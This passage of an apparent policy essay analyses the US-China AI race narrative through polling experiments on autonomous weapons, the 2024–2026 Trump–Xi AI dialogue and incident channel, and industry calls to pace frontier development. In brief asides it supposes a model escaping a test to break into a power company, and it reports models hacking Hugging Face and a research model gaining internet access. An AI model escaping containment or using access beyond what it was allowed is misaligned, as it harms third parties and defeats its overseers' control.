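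Europe can consistently want both its own computing centres and a slowdown, since the centres would make it less dependent on American ones and a slowdown would give it time to build them. As with China, a wish for restraint could come from fear of AI, being behind, or both. But Canada and Britain aren't the countries that would need to slow down. The EU's main leverage over the leading developers is its market, since they have to follow its AI Act to sell there.

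Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said in 2025 that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers". In Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, says Britain has little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI. He thinks its best hope is to lead in using it. That would be a different contest, in which a country gains by spreading AI through its economy and does not need to reach AGI first.

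Indian leaders talk more about access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, where he called for common standards and for making AI available to all, especially in poorer countries. His government also pays for computing power and for Indian language models. AI Frontiers treats India as a country that might balance between the powers, keeping fairly friendly relations with China while its economy is closely tied to American technology companies. The balance isn't even, since India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020.

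The United Arab Emirates has come closer to siding with the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, moved to cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The following year, the Emirati and American governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates gained access to advanced chips this way, but it also became more dependent on the American government's permission to use them.

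All four governments are investing in AI, but mostly to secure a supply of it or to profit from its use. They are joining the race in that they want more computing power, and several of their leaders call it a race, but that doesn't mean they expect to build superintelligence first.

When such countries press for coordination, they are likely to ask for more than safety. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), a proposal for talks at the United Nations, calls for a shared system for evaluating the most advanced models and fairer access to AI, while leaving national sovereignty intact. Those aims can conflict. If the United States and China agreed to stop releasing their most capable open models, a catastrophe might become less likely, but countries that rely on those models would become more dependent on the two governments.

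## What changes when people are told about a rival

People who distrust a rival country may also want their own country to develop AI faster, but a poll that finds both opinions can't show that one causes the other. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change what people hear about the rival and see whether their answers change. Most of these studies have asked about AI weapons, where a rival's progress is easiest to see as a threat.

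### The same question with a rival added

In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether their country should develop autonomous weapons that use AI. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that more people opposed the weapons than supported them, but a majority was in favour when asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support rose from 12% to 25%. The headline mentions China, but Vigers and Lall describe a question about other nations in general.

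Brookings, a Washington think tank, had found much the same in August 2018, when it surveyed 2,000 adult internet users through Google Surveys. It asked whether AI should be developed for warfare, and then whether it should be developed "if we know adversaries already are developing" it.

| Poll | Situation | Support | Oppose | Support among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | No rival mentioned | 30% | 39% | 43% |
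| Brookings, 2018 | Adversaries already developing AI for war | 45% | 25% | 64% |
| Gallup, 2025 | No rival mentioned | 39% | 48% | 45% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Other nations develop the weapons first | 53% | 32% | 62% |

The share of people without an opinion hardly changed in either poll, so most of the new support probably came from former opponents. Leaving out the undecided, the two polls also gave very similar results, although they were seven years apart and ChatGPT, the chip controls and many speeches about the race came in between. The questions and samples differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. But there is no sign here that Americans have come to take a rival's AI weapons for granted, since mentioning them still raises support.

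These answers look like the reasoning in an assurance game, in which a country prefers to hold back if its rival does. In Gallup's poll, at least 14% of people supported the weapons only when other nations had them. At most 39% supported them whether or not other nations had them, and at most 32% opposed them either way.

In the first question, Gallup didn't tell people that other countries were refraining from building AI weapons, though. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so many people were probably already thinking of foreign AI weapons when they answered. If Gallup had also asked what people would want if other countries had agreed not to build them, support might have been well below 39%.

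Asking the same people a second question is also a weak way to measure the effect of mentioning a rival. As in the poll by America's New Majority Project, some may guess which answer the pollster expects and give it. Others will repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which could hide a real change of mind. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger.

Random assignment would avoid both problems. Gallup surveyed 3,128 people, so it could have asked each question of a random half of them and still easily detected a 14-point difference.

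The answer options also affect the results. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey in which 53% of Americans were very concerned about other nations using military AI against their country. But only 21% wanted to develop and deploy weapons controlled by AI, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them. Someone who chose the research option might well have told Gallup that they supported development, especially if other nations had gone first.

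### Telling only some people about the competition

Charli Carpenter had found widespread opposition among Americans to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran one of the first survey experiments on these weapons to find out how firm that opposition was. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) reports that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for instance because they worked better than other weapons or would protect American troops.

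Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied that he had chosen them because people already opposed the weapons, and that he strongly suspected unfavourable scenarios would increase opposition. The experiment therefore tested whether opponents could be won over, but it didn't measure how supporters would react to unfavourable scenarios.

In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. Gallup's figures suggest that this claim is too strong for the whole public, because almost a third of Americans still opposed the weapons when other nations had them. Horowitz also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit.

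A newer experiment, *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of a rival. Among 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them.

Few Americans can feel threatened by a British or Japanese weapon, so the result for allies suggests that fear of an enemy is not the whole explanation. People may dislike being behind any country, or they may conclude that a weapon must be useful and acceptable if friendly countries are building it. A pollster who mentions only adversaries will attribute the whole effect to rivalry.

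DiGiuseppe and colleagues also asked about global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Hearing about competition from other countries made people more willing to arm, but it had no effect on their support for such cooperation, so it apparently didn't make them less willing to negotiate. This is evidence against what critics of the race narrative often assume, that talk of a rival turns the public against agreements.

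A government could therefore have public support both for building weapons and for seeking limits on them. But its rival would see the weapons more clearly than the public's support for limits, and might respond by building more. In a security dilemma, both countries could end up with more weapons even if both publics favoured an agreement throughout.

### Three messages about an arms race

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, and it is still the best-known one on the American race with China. They began by telling all 2,000 respondents that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", in which the two countries were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One randomly chosen group read nothing else. Each of the other three read a short news article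 with one of these messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted an official from the National Security Council.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all of humanity. The article quoted Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two policies. The first was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint work between laboratories and common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

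On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperating with China and spending more on military AI. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the more people liked one policy, the less they liked the other, and 0 would mean no such relation. Support for cooperation was therefore almost no help in predicting support for military spending. Only 29% of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more investment, so most people did not want both.

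The low correlation is evidence against the idea that the public divides into racers and coordinators. It is also surprising, because Zhang and Dafoe had stated each policy's downside when they asked about it. Some people may have ignored those downsides, or thought that military strength would push China to negotiate. Others probably had no settled view and answered the two questions more or less separately.

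Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the figure is ambiguous. If half the public had supported investment, a fall of 27 percentage points would leave 23%, while a relative fall of 27% would leave about 37%. GovAI's appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, gives no effect sizes for this experiment, but it gives those for several others as points on the answer scale, so the figure most likely means a fall of 0.27 points. That would be equivalent to 27 in every 100 people moving one step down the scale, for example from agreeing somewhat to being neutral. This would be a modest change and should not be reported as a quarter of the public changing sides.

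According to the appendix, about 13% of people answered "don't know" to each statement, and the share was nearly the same in every group, so the article didn't produce its effect by leading supporters of investment to answer "don't know".

GovAI also concludes that people who read this article were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation was −0.12 in their group and −0.06 in the group that read no article. With about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

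Even the main effect needs some caution. The articles quoting Musk and Hawking both included warnings of a catastrophic war, but only the Musk article had a significant effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or Hawking's appeal to humanity distracted from the danger. The result could also be chance, because three articles and two policies make six comparisons. If no article had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance.

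The nationalist article changed little, but Zhang and Dafoe's experiment can't show whether the race narrative itself persuades people. Even the comparison group had just read that an arms race with China was beginning, so the experiment measured only what an extra argument adds. To measure the effect of reading about the race, they would have needed another group that read nothing about China.

They also asked how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on particular problems. The average answer was 48% for making sure that AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Both figures are above 36%, the chance of restraint at which holding back becomes worthwhile in the worked model at the higher level of danger. But people can think joint safety research is fairly likely and still doubt that China would slow its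 own AI development. These answers also date from before the chip controls.

### Who the enemy is, and what people think of AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans, and many of the earlier experiments involved terrorist targets, which may have made people more willing to approve of autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, therefore ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards. They varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what people read about the risk that the weapons would hit the wrong targets.

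Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the type of enemy had no significant effect on support. Information about risk did affect support, similarly in all four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

This doesn't conflict with DiGiuseppe and colleagues' finding. Everyone in the four-country experiment read about an enemy, so it couldn't measure the effect of introducing one, and an aggressive state isn't necessarily building the same weapons. The result on risk may be more useful to people who hope for coordination, because if Chinese and American people react alike to evidence that a weapon makes mistakes, a warning about the technology could work in both countries. But the warning in this case was about hitting the wrong people, which is easier to picture than losing control of a superintelligence.

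Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and compared how well different attitudes predict support for military AI, without varying what respondents read. Respondents rated six uses from 1 to 7. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers then estimated how much support differs between people who differ in one attitude but match on the other attitudes measured.

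| Attitude, one point higher | Difference in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes justified and useful | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| China, Russia and the United States behave responsibly | −0.02 |

A person's general opinion of AI was by far the best predictor of their attitude to military AI, while trust in the major powers predicted very little. When Jungherr and colleagues analysed trust in Russia, the United States and China separately, they found that Finns, Germans, Italians and Spaniards who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI. So were Americans and Britons who trusted the United States. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including the United States and Taiwan.

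Americans who trust China least evidently don't support military AI more than others do, at least not by enough to detect. This suggests that fear of China isn't the main reason Americans support it. But trusting a government to behave responsibly is different from believing that it is about to deploy new weapons. DiGiuseppe and colleagues asked more directly about competition and found that Americans who saw more of it from other countries were more favourable to lethal AI weapons.

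Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who see more risks in AI would support military AI less, but those people supported it more. One of their explanations is a security dilemma, in which people think AI is dangerous, expect adversaries to use it anyway, and conclude that their own country needs it too. A shared danger would then become a reason to race. Their other explanation is that people who see large risks simply think AI is powerful, for good and ill.

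Belief in AI's benefits, belief in its risks and confidence in international rules all went with higher support, and the last of these also surprised the researchers. Another possible explanation is that some people rate almost any statement highly, which alone would strengthen all three associations. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could tell a random half of respondents that AI is dangerous and then test whether this makes them want their army to have more of it or less.

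### Good and bad news about America in China

Hardly anyone has run such experiments on Chinese opinion of the United States and AI. The closest is part of a 2025 survey by CISS at Tsinghua University, which used news about US-China trade. Three groups read positive, neutral or negative reports, and a fourth read nothing. All four groups then rated the United States out of 100.

| News read beforehand | Average rating of the United States |
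|---|---|
| None | 40.67 |
| Positive | 48.05 |
| Neutral | 49.82 |
| Negative | 35.27 |

Neutral news improved the rating at least as much as positive news did. People who read nothing had to rely on what they already remembered about the United States, and if most of that was hostile, a neutral report would have been favourable by comparison. Or people may have recognised the positive reports as praise and discounted them. The difference between the neutral and positive groups is small enough that it could be due to chance.

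Opinions on policy moved less than the ratings. In every group, between 47% and 52% thought the trade war hurt both sides. Even among Chinese respondents who had read positive news about America, 49% completely supported retaliation against American tariffs, compared with 56% of those who had read nothing.

The four groups may also have differed from the start. In the group that read nothing, 57% were unwilling to study, work or live in the United States, compared with 33% of all respondents. CISS says this was the most negative group, so people who had just read bad news about America were more willing to go there than people who had read nothing. That is hard to explain as an effect of the news. CISS doesn't say how large the groups were or how people were assigned to them, so the differences in ratings could partly reflect who was in each group.

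The ratings at least move in a plausible direction, and they fit the rise in friendly feeling that Kafura and colleagues recorded after the May 2025 trade deal. But none of this involved AI, so it is a guess that a Chinese public in a better mood about trade would also worry less about American AI.

### From weapons to AI in general

The race narrative is easiest to justify for weapons. If a rival has autonomous drones and your army doesn't, you are less safe, whereas you might benefit from a rival's medical AI. A threat that moves opinion on drones by 14 points may not have the same effect on opinion about chatbots or superintelligence research.

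One poll suggests that the effect extends beyond weapons. When America's New Majority Project asked about developing AI quickly in general, its warning about China moved opinion as much as Gallup's question did. But even then only a third of people favoured speed, and the pollsters had asked the same people twice. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of Americans want to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Gallup didn't repeat that question with a rival mentioned.

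Matching a rival is also different from trying to beat it. Gallup asked about weapons that other nations had developed first, and someone who says yes may accept their own country coming second, as long as it catches up. In the race narrative, coming second means losing for good, so a country has to hurry before it knows what its rival will do. Support for building a weapon that others already have doesn't show support for rushing to build one first.

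It would help to know how people react to accurate news about the state of the race. Zhang and Dafoe proposed such a study in 2019. They had found that Americans rated China's AI research slightly higher than their own country's, and they worried that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions. Researchers could tell one random group that Chinese models are about seven months behind and another that China has nearly caught up, then ask both to choose between safety rules, faster development and an agreement with China.

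### How long the effects last, and whether they reach leaders

Zhang and Dafoe and CISS both measured people's opinions right after they had read a short article. Neither reports asking them again later. Opinions on this subject may change quickly because, as Horowitz notes, most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no real opinion until somebody asks. Opinions formed in response to a single sentence are probably easy to reverse.

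Outside a survey, people also hear the other side. On the news, a general who doubts that Chinese drones work may follow a senator who warns about them, so Horowitz recommended testing arguments for and against the weapons. But people also hear real political messages many times and from sources they trust. Zhang and Dafoe thought that opinion articles or videos might work better than their short texts, and cited research by Coppock and colleagues on the lasting effects of newspaper opinion pieces, though those pieces weren't about a foreign rival's AI.

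These findings are harder to apply to leaders because all the studies sampled the public. A national security adviser has read far more about Chinese AI than any survey respondent and already has firm views, so one more paragraph would be unlikely to change them. Officials also have to weigh intelligence reports, budgets and their own careers. Trump's decision to postpone his AI order shows that an argument about China can reach a president at the right moment, but not how much it influenced the decision.

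Public opinion could still affect leaders indirectly, by making some policies politically safer than others. Jungherr and colleagues think the public accepts military AI under some conditions, and is least accepting when a machine kills without human oversight. They didn't study whether governments pay attention to these views. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about two months after Gallup found that more Americans opposed AI weapons than supported them. The contracts were for AI work in general, so the department didn't defy public opinion on weapons by awarding them, but nothing about the awards suggests it was waiting for public support.

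Much of the influence probably runs from officials and campaigners to the public. According to Horowitz, they know more than the public about foreign policy, and how they present an issue shapes what people think of it. An American official who wants more money for autonomous weapons can mention that China is building them and expect some opponents to change their minds. The experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues suggests that the same official could propose talks on limiting those weapons without losing public support for the talks.

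## What Washington and Beijing did when they negotiated

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, an official dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they announced no limit on what either country may develop. Leaders who treat the dangers of AI as a reason to coordinate should be willing to limit their own developers if the other side does the same, while those who treat them as a reason to race may still hold talks but will refuse anything that slows them down.

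| Leaders' meeting | Result on AI | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A sentence in both governments' summaries | Trump succeeded Biden two months later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An official dialogue on AI | An agreement to hold talks | A first session in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another session by November, and a channel for AI incidents | Nearly identical wording in both governments' lists of results | No mention of either in China's account of the next summit |
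| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | A spoken description by an American official | No explanation of how it would work by 28 November |

None of the published accounts mentions a signed document on AI.

### The nuclear understanding of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

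The promise required the United States to change very little, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed it to keeping a human involved in nuclear launch decisions. Few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so neither government needed to trust the other. Even if China had broken its word, the United States would have had no reason to automate its own launch decisions. The understanding shows that the two governments could state a common interest, but not that either would give something up for it.

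It also does not cover most uses of AI in nuclear forces. A president could personally make the final decision but have only a few minutes to do so and rely on a false alarm from an AI system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests the two countries divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps, identify the risks at each, and look for red lines both can accept.

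Sun also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. A three-way summit would be an obvious place to bring Russia in. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held one in China in November 2026 and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### From Beijing to the first session

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, compared China's summary of the summit with the White House's and called the meeting a "maintenance check" on relations, with only a few major results.

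Six days after leaving Beijing, Trump postponed his executive order on AI and gave America's lead over China as a reason. He had just agreed to discuss the risks of AI with China, yet he would not accept even voluntary reviews of American models if they might narrow that lead.

The dialogue took four months to start. In July, Reuters' sources expected a session shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York a few days before the visit. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was only the first under Trump. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify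 each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Both governments published lists of results on 26 September, after Xi's three-day visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That passage nearly matches the one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments wrote that they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents, but the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and China promised one "in November 2026".

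But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are mainly about AI far more capable than people. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's list uses only "AI". The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason for caution when one government reports what the other has agreed to.

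Chinese officials made the agreement sound more active than it did in the list. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the passage both governments published, the leaders had agreed only to exchange views and set up the channel.

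The channel could be useful if it works. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns in the same collection as Sun that governments may mistake an AI system's failure for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese model escaped during a test and broke into an American power company, a quick call from Beijing might stop American officials from retaliating. But a government that had ordered such an attack could make the same call, so the Americans would want evidence, such as records of what the model did. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what each must hand over.

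Neither government has published such details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model in its defence because the safeguards on closed American models had stopped it from using those. If the two sides defined incidents broadly, the United States would have to tell China about an attack like this by an American model, but under a narrow definition China might learn of a dangerous failure only from the news.

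The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but had not yet done so. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a summit without major breakthroughs. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thinks regular contact between officials and armed forces could make stable relations more durable. Durability matters because, as Jervis stresses, leaders cannot bind their successors.

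### What each leader said about the other

A few hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too and that the only guardrail America needed was its Department of Justice. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

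According to China's summary of the talks, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Trump himself said that Xi wanted to leave AI alone, so each government was claiming the other's support.

Xi described his own position differently than Trump did. In The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he speaks of ensuring that the development of AI "is always under human control". The newspaper interprets this as some openness to setting boundaries, though Xi named none. He also said the countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Since his government complains about chip controls, this is also a request to relax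 them.

Trump's opposition to curbs is well documented because he repeated it to the United Nations, on social media and to reporters. The friendlier words come from Chinese officials, who had an interest in reporting them. Stan says the White House hadn't published its own account of the meeting by the following morning.

Roytburg concludes that the Trump administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up", but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A president can refuse every limit on American companies and still want a phone call if a Chinese model attacks an American bank. Trump publicly rejected control over development, and the agreements he accepted didn't include any.

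### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

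The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. After the talks, Voice of America found no written statement that included the agreement Bessent described.

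Bessent described the agreement in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

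If the understanding required human involvement in every military decision, a drone could not choose and attack a target by itself. If it covered only the launch of major operations, a general could order an invasion and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. This narrower version would barely restrict either country's armed forces, since neither is likely to let software start a war. Neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

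The understanding still covers more than the one from 2024. Sun had suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and Bessent's description would extend it to conventional war as well. But the understanding is weaker in form, because both governments put the 2024 principle in writing.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". So he treated AI's danger as a reason to coordinate when a machine might start a war, but as a reason to stay ahead when people might use Chinese models in cyberattacks. His argument for staying ahead resembles the conditional belief, since he wanted to counter dangerous Chinese models with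 better American ones.

The administration also acted on the second argument. Its new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad took effect the day Trump and Xi met.

There is little sign that the promises made in September were kept. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a November session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. The South Korean news agency Yonhap had suggested in September that the promised session might be the leaders' meeting itself. If so, the dialogue took place on schedule, but its main result was an understanding that only one side has described. Trump and Xi's next chance to put something in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

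### Pressure from the AI companies

The heads of American companies had spent years citing the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2026, some of them and many of their employees began asking for ways to slow down.

In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Tools for controlling that process would be useful even to a government that hadn't yet decided to slow it.

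In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

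This is evidence against the strongest version of the race narrative, in which stopping is too risky for anyone. But a pause of less than two weeks carries little risk for a company whose country is months ahead. Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

On 23 September, Amodei, Altman and Delangue addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and later a global alert system. This order makes sense in an assurance game because each step would give governments some evidence about whether the others keep their word before they risk more.

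In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined American legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

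One such wait would shorten the United States' lead by at most two or three months, and probably less, because the company's researchers could keep working without the new model. But if every generation of models required another wait and China didn't wait, the lead could eventually disappear. Amodei's plan would be much easier to sustain if chip controls also slowed China or if China agreed to wait too, though the controls may make that agreement harder to reach.

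According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. The charge has some basis, since Roytburg points out that rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued at the Security Council that the bigger risk is a few companies and countries controlling AI. But the waiting period would mainly affect companies with the most powerful models, including Anthropic, so it is an odd choice for a company that only wants to hold back others. Congress could also exempt small developers from the testing rules, which would answer much of the objection while keeping the safeguards.

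The industry's campaign probably didn't start the talks. Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue in May, and Reuters reported the plan for a September session a week before the employees published their letter. Bessent's proposal for notifying China about incidents resembles what Amodei requested at the Security Council, but Bessent met He Lifeng before Amodei spoke. Company heads may have influenced Bessent privately, or Bessent and Amodei may have responded to the same incidents.

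### Why accidents were easier to discuss than limits

Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a broad agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. The summit's results were close to this forecast, and the worked model helps explain why.

Suppose misread AI accidents could cause a crisis between the two countries, and this risk lowers each country's payoff by 3 points in every outcome. An incident channel that removed the risk would raise every payoff by 3 but leave the differences between racing and holding back unchanged, so a country that preferred to race would still prefer to race. Both governments could therefore agree to a channel without settling whether AI is dangerous, who is ahead or whether the other side can be trusted.

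A limit on development is harder because either country could gain a lead by breaking it. If both promised not to train models above a certain size, each would want to inspect the other's data centres, which could expose secrets. The two governments would also have to agree on how many chips China may buy, and loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September.

The leading country would also have more to lose, at least in the short run. If both countries stopped at the same level of capability, American companies would give up more of their current advantage than Chinese ones. If each had to slow down by the same proportion, the gap might remain, but inspectors would need to measure speed as well as size. Negotiators could argue for years about which rule was fair.

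Verification alone doesn't explain the pattern. Sun points out that both countries keep their nuclear forces secret and that these forces are very hard to check, yet the leaders agreed on nuclear weapons first. They could agree because they were stating a principle that each had its own reasons to follow. If they tried to specify which warning systems may use AI, they would run into the same secrecy. Sun therefore recommends building on the principle in military matters and leaving detailed technical cooperation to less sensitive subjects, such as the risk that terrorists use AI to make biological weapons.

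Both governments can easily condemn misuse because they can imagine a terrorist doing it, but preventing it would be harder, since China encourages companies to publish open models, which anyone can download and modify. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China and many poorer countries could use that argument against any US proposal to restrict open models.

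### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Fear of AI had grown. In April, Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software, alarmed Bessent, who later negotiated with China. In September, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concerns about catastrophic risk.

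But Trump himself called fears about AI a hoax that month, and a president who took the 10% estimate seriously would have good reason to seek mutual restraint. The two governments acted as if they were more worried about cyberattacks and accidents than about loss of control. Those dangers justify better communication even to someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction.

Trade explains how the talks were set up better than it explains what they covered. Bessent and He Lifeng also led the trade negotiations. China's list of eight results puts the AI dialogue two places below a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, it would have welcomed any talks that kept relations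 calm, whatever it thought of AI.

However, the United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for closer coordination on safety. If China was trading cooperation on AI for better access to chips, it got a poor deal. Xi may have wanted the talks for their own sake, or he may still hope for chips later.

The two sides also suspect each other of negotiating from weakness. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Many Americans suspect that China favours restraint because it is behind. A side that thinks its rival is negotiating only out of weakness has a reason to keep racing and wait for better terms.

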